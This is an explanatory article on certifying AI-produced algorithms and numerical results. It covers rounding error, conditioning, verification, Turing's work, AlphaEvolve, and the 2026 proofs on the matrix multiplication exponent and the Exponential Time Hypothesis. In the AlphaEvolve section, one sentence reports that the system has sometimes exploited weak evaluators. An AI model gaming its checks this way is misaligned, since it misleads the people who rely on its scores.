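# Algorithms and Numerical Results Produced by AI: How They Are Certified and What Happens When They Are Not Checked

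## What it means for a computed result to be guaranteed

AI systems now do work that only mathematicians and specialist programmers used to do. They produce new algorithms with proofs of how fast they run, programs with proofs that they meet their requirements, and code that simulates physical systems. Some of this work comes in such volume that nobody will read it. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups that is about 43 million lines long. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) mentions that proof and adds that coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs largely on their own, now produce numerical software far faster than an expert can review it. Anyone who wants to use such a result, say to size a beam or set a drug dose, needs a reason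 to believe it other than having read it.

A guarantee is one such reason. Here the word mostly means a quantitative guarantee, a proved statement that includes a number, such as a limit on an algorithm's running time or on the error of its answer. The proof distinguishes a guarantee from a good track record. Every guarantee has conditions and rules out only some kinds of error, so it helps to begin with how computed numbers go wrong.

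### Where the error in a computed number comes from

In *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order*, the mathematicians John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine (1947) called a numerical solution "meaningless, unless there is an estimate of the total error". They traced that error to four sources, which are easy to see when an engineer computes how far a loaded beam bends.

The equation itself may be wrong. For example, beam theory can treat one end of the beam as perfectly clamped, but no laboratory has such a clamp. The data may also be wrong, since the load and the stiffness are measured. Discretization adds another error, because a computer cannot solve an equation that holds at infinitely many points, so the program replaces it with a finite set of equations on a grid or mesh. A finer grid usually reduces this error, but not always. Von Neumann and Goldstine recall a 1927 result by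 Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy, who showed that a step-by-step approximation to a well-behaved equation of motion can be unstable however small the steps, unless the time step is short enough for the grid spacing. Finally, the computer introduces error when it rounds numbers during the calculation.

The list leaves out coding mistakes because the four errors on it arise even in a program that does exactly what its author intended. Coding mistakes matter just as much, but they are harder to bound, because no theorem limits how much a dropped minus sign can change the result.

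Much of the theory starts with rounding. Computers do most numerical work in floating-point arithmetic, where each number has a fixed number of significant digits. When an exact result needs more digits, the computer rounds it to a nearby number that fits. Nicholas Higham's *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* (2020) defines the unit roundoff, u, as 2⁻ᵗ for a binary format with t digits. Rounding a number x to the nearest available one gives x(1 + δ), with δ no larger than u in size, unless x is too large for the format (overflow) or too close to zero (underflow). In double precision, the usual format for scientific work, u is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, and in single precision it is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Many published tolerances instead use the "machine epsilon", which is twice u.

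Standard arithmetic keeps the relative error of each addition or multiplication within u, but the relative error of a whole calculation can be larger. In double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, a relative error of one part in 10¹⁶. Subtracting 10¹⁶ then gives 0, although the true answer is 1.

### A small residual and a wrong answer

The forward error of a computed answer is its distance from the true answer, usually expressed as a fraction of the true answer. This is the error users care about, but they can seldom measure it because they do not have the true answer.

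The backward error is how much the input would have to change for the computed answer to be exactly right. James Wilkinson developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. It is appealing because, as Higham explains in *What Is Backward Error?* (2020), if the change is no bigger than the uncertainty already in the data, the answer is as good as anyone can expect.

The residual is the amount by which a computed answer fails to satisfy the equation. For a system of linear equations Ax = b and a candidate solution x̂, the residual is b − Ax̂, which takes little computation.

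The condition number measures how much a problem can magnify a small relative change in its data into a relative change in its exact answer. For a system with matrix A, *What Is a Condition Number?* (Higham, 2020) gives it as κ(A) = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖, where the double bars stand for a measure of a matrix's size. A problem with a large condition number is called ill conditioned. As a rule of thumb, the forward error is at most about the condition number times the backward error.

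Two equations are enough to show why this matters:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The exact solution is x = 1, y = 1. Suppose a program returns x = 2, y = 0. This answer satisfies the first equation exactly. In the second, the left side is 2 and the right side is 2.0001, so the residual is 0.0001. The tolerance is the largest residual or error that a requirement allows. A test with a tolerance of 0.001 would pass this answer, even though x is twice its true value and y is 0 instead of 1.

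The backward error looks just as harmless, since changing the right-hand side from 2.0001 to 2, a change of 0.005%, makes (2, 0) the exact solution. But the condition number is large. If we measure a vector by its largest entry and a matrix by its largest row sum (ignoring signs), then ‖A‖ is 2.0001 and ‖A⁻¹‖ is 20,001, so the condition number, their product, is about 40,000. Multiplying 0.005% by 40,000 gives a limit of about 200% on the forward error, and the actual error of 100% is within this limit. The equations describe two almost parallel lines, so a point can move far along one while staying very close to the other.

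The answer (2, 0) is wrong if the 2.0001 is exact. But if the 2.0001 is a measurement accurate to three decimal places, (2, 0) and (1, 1) fit the data equally well, and no software can determine which is correct.

The condition number also shows how much precision the problem needs. A solver with a backward error near u would get about eleven correct digits here in double precision, and only two or three in single. In half precision, a 16-bit format that many AI chips offer for speed, 1.0001 rounds to 1 and 2.0001 rounds to 2, so the two equations become identical and no longer have a unique solution.

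The effect also occurs outside contrived pairs of equations. The University of Colorado's *Example of an ill-conditioned linear system* has five equations with ordinary-looking fractions as coefficients. A candidate solution leaves a residual of only 0.00001 in each equation, but its third entry has the wrong sign and its fourth is more than three times too large.

### Kinds of guarantee

Guarantees differ in what they limit and in which inputs they cover.

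A worst-case running time is an upper limit on the number of steps an algorithm takes on any input of a given size. Gaussian elimination, the school method of solving linear equations by removing one unknown at a time, needs about n³/3 multiplications for n equations, whatever the coefficients. For 1,000 equations, that is about 333 million. Theorists often state such limits only up to a constant factor, and the unstated constant can be large enough to make a provably fast algorithm useless in practice.

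An approximation ratio limits how far a solution can be from the best one when finding the best would take too long. Suppose a museum wants a camera at at least one end of every corridor and wants to buy as few as possible. A simple method is to pick a corridor with no camera, put one at each end, and repeat until every corridor has one. The corridors picked never share an end, so any arrangement needs a separate camera for each of them. The method uses two for each, so it never uses more than twice the minimum number of cameras on any floor plan.

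An error bound over all permitted inputs is the numerical counterpart. Demmel, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS*, give a good example for matrix multiplication, one of the basic operations in the BLAS, a standard set of linear algebra routines. To earn their grade "A", a program that multiplies two n-by-n matrices A and B must satisfy, in every entry of the product,

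|computed − exact| ≤ f(n) · ε · (|A| · |B|)

Here ε is the machine precision, f(n) is a factor that grows with the size of the matrices, and |A| is A with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The bound holds, even for matrices nobody has tested, provided that no number overflows and any underflow is comparatively small. It does not guarantee correct digits in every entry, because when large terms cancel and leave a small exact value, the permitted error can be larger than that value.

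An enclosure is a range proven to contain a single answer. For example, the square root of 2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415, because 1.414² is 1.999396 and 1.415² is 2.002225. Those two multiplications prove the bounds whether the numbers came from an expert, an AI system or a guess. For longer calculations, interval arithmetic produces enclosures by computing with ranges and always rounding them outward, so that the true value stays inside.

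Finally, a probabilistic bound allows a small chance of failure. If a simulation runs 10,000 independent random trials and reports the fraction that end in a breakdown, a standard theorem (Hoeffding's inequality) puts that fraction within 0.02 of the true probability, with at least 99.9% confidence. The chance of failure here comes from the simulation's own random draws, so the bound holds for any system being simulated. When von Neumann and Goldstine wrote that a computer can "usually" invert a matrix of order 50 with a loss of 10 decimal digits, they meant for most randomly chosen matrices. That is much less reassuring to someone with one particular matrix, especially since the matrices that occur in practice are often far from random.

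Certificates and proof assistants let a recipient check a guarantee without trusting whoever supplied it. A certificate is data delivered with an answer that lets a simpler, independent program confirm the answer. For instance, the factors 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 is not prime, and multiplying them is far easier than finding them. A residual alone does not certify accuracy, as (2, 0) shows, but a residual together with a proved limit on the problem's sensitivity can. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software that checks every step of a formal proof, so it can confirm statements about infinitely many inputs at once. It confirms the formal statement under its assumptions and axioms, but not that the statement matches the claim people have in mind, as Fountoulakis and colleagues stress.

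### Verification and validation

All of these guarantees take the problem as given. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which means checking whether a computation solves the stated problem correctly, from validation, which means checking whether that was the right problem to solve. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a short guide by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), treats verification as a matter of mathematics and validation as a matter of physics. For example, a proof that a program solves the beam equation to six digits verifies the computation. Validating the equation for a particular beam with an imperfect clamp requires measurements on real beams.

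ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module, divides verification into two parts. Code verification looks for programming mistakes, typically by running the program on a problem with a known solution. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in the case the user cares about, where the exact solution is unknown. Passing code verification is little evidence that this error is small, because correct code still gives a bad answer on a mesh that is too coarse.

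Software engineers use the same two words slightly differently. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), a question-and-answer list that Steve Easterbrook drafted for NASA in the 1990s and later posted, defines verification as building the system right and validation as building the right system. Validation here means checking against the customer's needs instead of physics. In either sense, a result can pass its check and still fail to meet the need behind it, which makes it a false acceptance. For example, the answer (2, 0), accepted under a tolerance of 0.001, is a false acceptance for a user who needed the true x and y.

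### Turing's two papers

These concerns are as old as the electronic computer. In 1943 the statistician Harold Hotelling argued that solving n equations by elimination requires about 0.6n extra decimal digits, or 600 for 1,000 equations (Bueler, 2013, *Review of Turing (1948)*). By that estimate, elimination was hopeless for large systems. Alan Turing, then at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, replied in 1948 with *Rounding-Off Errors in Matrix Processes*.

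Turing argued that the errors in elimination depend mainly on the conditioning of the matrix and are normally quite moderate. He found matrices on which the error can roughly double with each added equation, but thought a person would have to be "very unlucky" to meet one. The case for elimination therefore rested partly on a theorem and partly on a judgment about which matrices arise in practice, supported by the practical experience of his colleague Leslie Fox.

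Turing's paper contains the earliest use of the term "condition number" that Higham could find when he wrote *Who Invented the Matrix Condition Number?* (2019). Ill-conditioning was already a known problem. In 1933 Mallock described an electrical equation-solving machine that whistled sharply when ill-conditioned equations kept it from settling. Turing remarked that people sometimes used "ill-conditioned" "merely as a term of abuse", and he defined a number to measure ill-conditioning. He also showed that conditioning depends on how a problem is written. He took a well-conditioned pair of equations and replaced one of them with a near-copy of the other. The new pair had exactly the same solution but was far more sensitive to rounding errors.

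Turing distinguished between asking how accurate a computed answer is and asking, before a calculation, whether a method will give accurate answers. People still confuse these two questions. For a computed inverse B of a matrix A, he answered the first using the residual I − AB, where I is the identity matrix. He spent most of the paper on the second.

A year after his work on rounding, Turing (1949) turned to mistakes in code. In *Checking a large routine*, a talk at the opening conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, he began with the example of a long addition. Someone who checks only the final total must go through the whole sum at one sitting, because of the carries. If the totals of the separate columns are also written down, the work splits into small independent checks. Turing proposed that programmers likewise write down assertions, statements of what the machine's memory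 should contain at chosen points in the program.

Turing's example computed the factorial n! = 1 × 2 × … × n by repeated addition. At one point in the inner loop, he asserted that the running total equals s × r!, where s and r are counters. The next step adds r! again, so the total should become (s + 1) × r!, which a checker can confirm without looking at anything else. To show that the program stops, Turing gave a quantity that shrinks at every step and observed that it can also serve as a limit on the running time. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, treats Turing's 1949 talk as the first of three founding papers on proving programs correct, followed by Robert Floyd's in 1967 and Tony Hoare's in 1969. According to Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, the audience does not seem to have seen the talk's importance, and the physicist Douglas Hartree objected to Turing's use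 of the word "induction".

Turing's claim in the talk holds only if the factorial is less than 2⁴⁰, the limit of a 40-bit memory word, and he wrote that he had ignored this condition. Since 15! is larger than 2⁴⁰, his proof does not cover the real machine from n = 15 onward.

### Why trust has rested on people

Such methods mostly did not replace trust in the programmers of numerical software. According to Fountoulakis and colleagues, for over five decades the main assurance for this software has been that experts wrote and reviewed it.

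The name on a numerical library carried real information, because it meant that someone had thought about the hard cases. Somebody who knew the theory of rounding errors had to choose the method, write it carefully, and recognize the inputs likely to break it. Rounding-error analysis depends on minute details. Turing noted that to analyze a product abc, one has to know whether the machine forms ab or bc first and how many figures it keeps in between. Testing could not replace this expertise, since even two 2-by-2 matrices in single precision allow 2²⁵⁶ combinations of bits, far too many to try. Outsiders often could not attempt a proof either, because vendors tend to keep their code private, as Demmel and colleagues point out. They add that even a test passed today may fail tomorrow, since a program can switch algorithms when the available hardware changes.

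That inference holds only if the author understands the code. Demmel and colleagues describe an open competition for fast matrix routines in which entries had to pass the organizers' tests to reach the leaderboard. The company behind it invited the people with the fastest entries to an event. One declined, explaining that he had read neither the problem specification nor the code his language model had written.

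## Which AI systems produce algorithms with guarantees

Algorithms produced by AI systems come with different kinds of support. Some are code that did well in tests. Others are finite objects, such as formulas, that a short program can check exactly. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems also produced theorems about running times, with proofs that cover every input. The same system can produce results with different kinds of support. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has produced exact formulas for multiplying matrices, but also a scheduling rule whose benefits Google knows only from measurement.

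### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve improves a program by trial and selection. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system picks an earlier program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt along with their scores.
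2. A language model proposes a change, usually by giving a piece of the existing code and the new code to put in its place.
3. The system makes the change and runs the evaluator. Candidates face easy tests first, and only promising ones go on to the expensive tests.
4. Promising programs go into the database with their scores. Later rounds build mostly on high scorers, but the database keeps some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.

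The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to generate many proposals and a stronger one to generate occasional better ones. It needed only thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions. AlphaEvolve could therefore use about 100 hours of computing to test a single proposal.

The language model can make many mistakes without spoiling the result, because a bad proposal normally gets a bad score. But this protection depends on the quality of the evaluator, and AlphaEvolve has sometimes exploited weak ones.

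### Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications

The standard method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, but more additions. Strassen's method still works when the entries are matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the standard method.

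AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For the previous 56 years, the best known method that worked over the real or complex numbers and could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices needed 49. Some formulas use fewer, but they can't be applied repeatedly because they fail when the entries are themselves matrices.

A method of this kind amounts to a table of coefficients that specifies which sums of entries to form before each multiplication and how to combine the products afterward. AlphaEvolve produced this table indirectly. It started from a standard numerical optimizer and, over 15 rounds of changes, turned it into a better program for finding such tables. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number.

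A numerical search tends to return coefficients like 0.4999998, which would make the method slightly wrong, so Novikov and colleagues rounded every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer during evaluation. Anyone can then check the method with a finite amount of exact arithmetic. Each of the 16 entries of the answer is a combination of products of one entry from the first matrix and one from the second. There are 16 × 16 = 256 such products, so there are 16 × 256 = 4,096 coefficients to compare with the correct ones. Sixty-four must be 1 and the rest 0. If they all match, the formula is correct for every pair of 4-by-4 matrices. Outside programmers have confirmed the formula with computer algebra software. The table of coefficients serves as a certificate, so they did not need to trust AlphaEvolve or understand how it searched.

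The reduction grows when the method is applied repeatedly to blocks. If n is a power of 4, the method multiplies n-by-n matrices with n^(log 48 / log 4) multiplications, or about n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method. For n = 1,024, the school method uses 1.07 billion multiplications and Strassen's uses 49⁵, or about 282 million. Five rounds of the new method use 48⁵, or about 255 million, which is 10% fewer than Strassen's.

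AlphaEvolve's formula is a mathematical advance, but Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that this saving has much practical value. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he points out that most matrices in applications contain real numbers, while the formula DeepMind published introduces complex ones, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. For real matrices, the formula therefore needs between 50 real multiplications, if only one of the 48 is complex, and 144, if all of them are. Strassen's method needs only 49, and the school method needs 64.

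AlphaEvolve also reduced the best known number of multiplications for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes. For instance, it cut the count for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-6 matrix from 93 to 90. For two 3-by-3 matrices, it only matched the best known count of 23, and nobody knows whether 23 is the minimum.

Davis also criticized DeepMind for leaving out details of its AlphaEvolve tests. DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, although the proven upper limit is 868. DeepMind published the statements of only the 13 problems where AlphaEvolve found something better, and did not say how much human effort or computing each result took. These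 omissions make it hard to estimate whether AlphaEvolve would help with a new problem, but they do not weaken the 593-sphere result, since anyone can check the spheres' positions.

### A proof that good approximations are hard to find

AlphaEvolve has also contributed to guarantees about what algorithms cannot do. Given a network, the MAX-4-CUT problem asks for a division of its nodes into four groups that puts as many links as possible between different groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, and most researchers believe no such method exists. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.)

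A division that is close to the best may be enough. Earlier work had shown that guaranteeing 98.83% of the best number of links is NP-hard. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve helped lower this figure to 98.7%. So, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 98.7% of the best on every network, though it may do better on most networks.

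The search program AlphaEvolve helped prove a statement about all algorithms. The proof uses a gadget, a small network that translates each piece of a problem already known to be hard into a piece of MAX-4-CUT. Mathematicians had already proved that any gadget with certain properties yields a limit on approximation, and better gadgets yield tighter limits, so AlphaEvolve only had to find a better gadget. Its gadget has 19 nodes, and some of the links carry 1,429 times the weight of others.

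Checking a gadget this large takes a lot of computation because there are 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) ways to assign its 19 nodes to four groups. AlphaEvolve also made the checking program 10,000 times faster by rewriting it, which let the search reach larger gadgets. But the researchers checked the final gadgets with the original brute-force program, so the theorem does not depend on checking code that an AI system wrote.

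A second result in the same work, on how hard it is to certify limits on the best two-group division of a random network, has weaker support. AlphaEvolve found unusual networks with as many as 163 nodes, where earlier computer searches had stopped at 10. Combined with new algorithms that people designed, these networks nearly settle the question, to within the third decimal place. But the link between such networks and hardness is a conjecture, and the result would lose its support if the conjecture is false.

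### What AlphaEvolve has changed in practice

Google uses AlphaEvolve's output in its data centers and chips. Novikov and colleagues describe four early uses, and the reasons to think the changed code still gives correct results differ between them.

| Use | Reported gain | Reason to expect correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centers | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | The new rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job |
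| Dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | The kernel runs 23% faster on average, and training takes 1% less time | The rule changes how the work is divided, not the mathematical operation |
| A circuit in Google's TPU chips | Removes unnecessary bits | Chip designers validated the change |
| FlashAttention, a routine in many language models | Runs 32% faster | AlphaEvolve's changes passed tests on random inputs, and experts then confirmed the final code for all possible inputs |

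In the first two uses, Google let AlphaEvolve make only choices that affect speed or efficiency, so a poor choice wastes resources but should not produce a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to use an AI system whose code nobody fully trusts. The protection is slightly weaker for matrix multiplication, because dividing the work differently can change the order of the additions, which can change how the result is rounded.

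The gains in the table are measurements and guarantee nothing about new cases. Google tested the matrix rule on sizes that AlphaEvolve had not used in its search, which is good evidence that the rule works more generally. But some sizes could still run slower than before, even with an average speedup of 23%.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the system's launch, lists many more uses. Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its chips, and the system cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. It also improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Outside Google, FM Logistic used it to find delivery routes that are 10.4% more efficient. The sequencing result alone outdates Davis's 2025 judgment that there was "zero evidence" that AlphaEvolve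 would be useful for science outside mathematics.

These results also rest on measurement. In one, AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that proposes settings for an electricity grid. The share of problems for which the network found a feasible setting, one that respects the grid's physical limits, rose from 14% to over 88%. The network still fails on up to 12% of the problems, so a grid operator would have to check every proposal. Checking a setting is much easier than finding one.

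### Fast code with measured accuracy

AutoNumerics-Zero searches for short programs that compute standard mathematical functions. Computers cannot calculate an exponential directly, so they approximate it with additions, multiplications and other basic operations. Mathematicians traditionally designed approximations that could reach any accuracy by using more operations, but a processor stores only a fixed number of digits, so accuracy beyond that is wasted. *AutoNumerics-Zero*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that an evolutionary search starting from an empty program produced a ten-operation program that computes exponentials to 14 significant figures. Earlier approximations of that size were more than a million times less accurate.

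For comparison, the textbook series for eˣ, cut off after the fifth power, also takes ten operations (five multiplications and five additions). At x = 1 it gives 2.71667 instead of 2.71828, so only the first three figures are right.

Fourteen figures correspond to a relative error of around 10⁻¹⁴, roughly 90 times the unit roundoff of double precision. That is enough for most simulations but not for a library routine that should be right to the last digit. A user would also want to know whether this accuracy holds for every input. In single precision, one can test every input because there are only 2³² bit patterns, or about 4.3 billion. Double precision has 2⁶⁴, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second, so a quantitative guarantee for every input requires a proof.

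MIT CSAIL's *AI-Guided Algorithm Discovery for Fast Linear Algebra* describes another tool that optimizes speed, in this case by building a solver for a user's own system of linear equations. One AI agent proposes code and another reviews it until a candidate beats a verified baseline. This shows that the solver was faster on the chosen problem, but not that it stays accurate when the matrix changes. Its accuracy then depends on the condition number and on how the solver handles rounding.

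### Algorithms with written proofs

Some guarantees cannot be established by testing, even in principle. For example, a privacy guarantee limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person in the data. No single output shows whether the limit holds, because that depends on what the algorithm would have output for different data.

Algorithmist, an AI research agent built on GitHub Copilot, writes algorithms together with proofs of their guarantees. It has separate stages for generating ideas, developing an algorithm and its proof, turning the proof into a program, and reviewing the proof, the program and whether the two match. Its developers tried it on privacy-preserving data analysis and on clustering, which means sorting data into groups of similar items. For clustering, a typical guarantee is an approximation ratio. Algorithmist produced algorithms that came with proofs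 and also worked well on data. In some settings it improved on known algorithms, and it found a subtle error in a published proof.

The proofs are in ordinary mathematical language, however, and AI agents review them. A user who has not read a proof relies on the agents' judgment and would not know if they had missed a gap in a convincing proof. To address this problem, OpenAI and Anthropic have also had a proof assistant check some of their larger results.

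### The matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication formula is one step in a search that began with Strassen. Theorists want to know how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n. They define the exponent ω as the smallest power for which about n^ω operations are enough, ignoring constant factors and allowing an arbitrarily small margin in the power. The school method gives an upper limit of 3 for ω, and Strassen's method lowers it to 2.81. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2026, decades of work had lowered the upper limit to 2.371177.

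In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to prove that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4 (2.25). The company announced the proof in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, as part of a large collection of results. The proof applies to exact arithmetic with complex numbers and counts each operation as one step. It shows that fast algorithms exist but does not construct one.

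Other researchers soon filled this gap. On October 27 the computer scientist Amir Shpilka posted an explanation of the proof with an explicit algorithm (Shpilka, 2026, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*). Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a self-contained construction that uses only integer arithmetic.

Pass's construction begins with polynomials instead of matrices. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by three others, P₁, P₂ and P₃, using only two multiplications. We multiply A by P₁ − zP₂ and by P₂ − zP₃, where z is the polynomials' variable. We then multiply the second result by z and add it to the first:

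A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) = AP₁ − z²AP₃

The terms with P₂ cancel. If the polynomials are short enough, AP₁ contains only powers of z below z², so we can read off AP₁ and AP₃ separately. The first of the two products then gives AP₂.

In the same way, c multiplications can do the work of c + 1. This alone saves nothing, because the polynomials being multiplied become slightly longer. But when c is large enough, a gap of unused powers opens between the first and last products. OpenAI's proof shows how to fit part of one more product into this gap, in the case where one multiplication computes three products. Pass generalized this to computing c + 2 products with c multiplications. Repeating the trick in many variables compounds the gain, and further steps turn it into a fixed formula for multiplying matrices in blocks, much like Strassen's.

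The exponent depends on c. For a given c, Pass's method reaches any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

This is about 2.37 for c = 10, 2.26 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000. It approaches 9/4 as c grows but never reaches it. The theorem is therefore that, for every margin γ above zero, there is an algorithm that takes at most a constant times n^(9/4 + γ) operations. Both the algorithm and the constant depend on γ.

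On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the 111-page argument works by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed amount, one could use it repeatedly to shrink certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. The repeated shrinking would take these networks below the minimum size set by a separate theorem. So the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is exactly 9/4, not 2 as commonly expected.

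OpenAI's paper also states that, for every n from 2 upward, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The company used the proof assistant Lean to check that the exponent is 9/4 for programs that add, subtract and multiply. Maier points out that the formal statement does not cover division or the lower bound for each size. That bound therefore depends on the written proof.

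### What an exponent leaves out

An exponent describes how the number of operations grows as n increases without limit, but it ignores constant factors, so it doesn't give the number of operations at any particular size. If an algorithm took a million times n^2.25 operations, it would need fewer than the n³ multiplications of the school method only when n^0.75 exceeded a million, which means n above 100 million. A matrix of that size has 10¹⁶ entries and takes up 80 petabytes in double precision. The million is hypothetical, but Pass describes the real algorithm's constants as enormous and calls the algorithm "galactic", a theorists' word for algorithms that outperform others only on absurdly large inputs.

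The lower limit is just as uninformative for small matrices. For n = 4, it means that at least 12 multiplications are needed, which doesn't settle whether AlphaEvolve's 48 could be reduced to 47. An older result had already shown that about 2.5n² multiplications are necessary, and the new limit is stronger only when n is above about 625.

The same caution applies to other running times. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, covers the theoretical computer science in OpenAI's October collection. It includes an O(2^(0.49n))-time algorithm for Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. A classic method takes about 2^(0.5n) steps. For 100 numbers, the new exponent halves the number of steps, but a larger constant factor could easily cancel that gain.

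Another entry is an algorithm that takes several strings of letters and finds a text containing all of them that is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one. The factor of two has no hidden constant and holds for any number of strings of any length. A practitioner can use such a guarantee directly, while an exponent mainly helps researchers decide where to look. The list also marks which results have a Lean proof, which is worth checking because OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

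An exponent also does not predict speed on a real machine. Processors spend much of their time moving data, which operation counts ignore. AlphaEvolve made Google's matrix kernel 23% faster by dividing the work differently, without changing the underlying mathematical operation. By contrast, using the 48-multiplication formula once in place of Strassen's saves 2% of the multiplications, and that figure does not account for additions.

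The theorems about ω assume exact arithmetic, so they do not account for rounding. Fast methods add entries together before multiplying and later subtract the unwanted parts. Suppose a method computes ab as (a + c)b − cb. With a = b = 1 and c = 10¹⁶, this becomes the earlier example in which double precision gives 0 instead of 1. For this reason, Strassen-like methods generally satisfy weaker error bounds than the school method.

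### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

The clearest example of a correct guarantee with no direct practical use came in October 2026 and concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition involves up to three variables and requires, for example, that x is true or y is false or z is true. The question is whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps.

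Cleverer algorithms were known, and the best took roughly 2^(0.39n) steps, but in the worst case they all took exponential time, with a fixed fraction of n in the exponent. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that this is unavoidable. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives a short introduction. Refuting the hypothesis requires an algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) time, meaning that the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. For example, a running time of 2^√n would qualify, and with 10,000 variables its exponent is 1% of n.

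OpenAI and Anthropic each produced an algorithm with guarantees in October 2026, and each had a proof formalized in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (short pieces of text). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The algorithm makes no random choices, so its time limit holds with no probability of failure. It also counts all the solutions, which is a harder problem than deciding whether one exists.

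OpenAI announced its refutation on October 26. The next day Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, published *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, which uses the parameters in OpenAI's own paper to calculate when its algorithm starts to save work. Szeider found that the version in the main text tries every possibility unless there are at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables. An improved version in an appendix does the same on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions), a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to be better than exhaustive search.

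A company that uses 3-SAT software to schedule aircraft or verify chips can therefore ignore the new algorithm. It matters to theorists because many results in their field say that some problem has no fast algorithm if the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, is true. Both versions are now known to be false. Anthropic's paper cites one such result, a theorem by Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk about edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. They proved that if the stronger hypothesis is true, no algorithm can compute the edit distance between two texts of length n in much less than n² steps. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer rules out a faster algorithm.

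*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation does not show that P = NP. A running time of 2^√n still grows faster than every fixed power of n. AlphaEvolve's limit for MAX-4-CUT still holds, because it assumes that P ≠ NP, not the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Szeider also compared OpenAI's formal statement with its paper. The Lean version states the intended result correctly, but its limit on the running time is weaker than the paper's. That limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

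### Are guarantees becoming more common?

Although many proofs have appeared within a few months, the best available figures do not show that a growing share of AI's output comes with guarantees. Fountoulakis and colleagues counted papers on the preprint server arXiv about formalization, which means writing mathematics in a language that a proof assistant can check. The number rose from about 15 a month in early 2024 to about 160 in September 2026. Over the same period, the number of new public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that mention Lean 4 or its mathematical library, Mathlib, rose from about 60 a month to almost 3,000.

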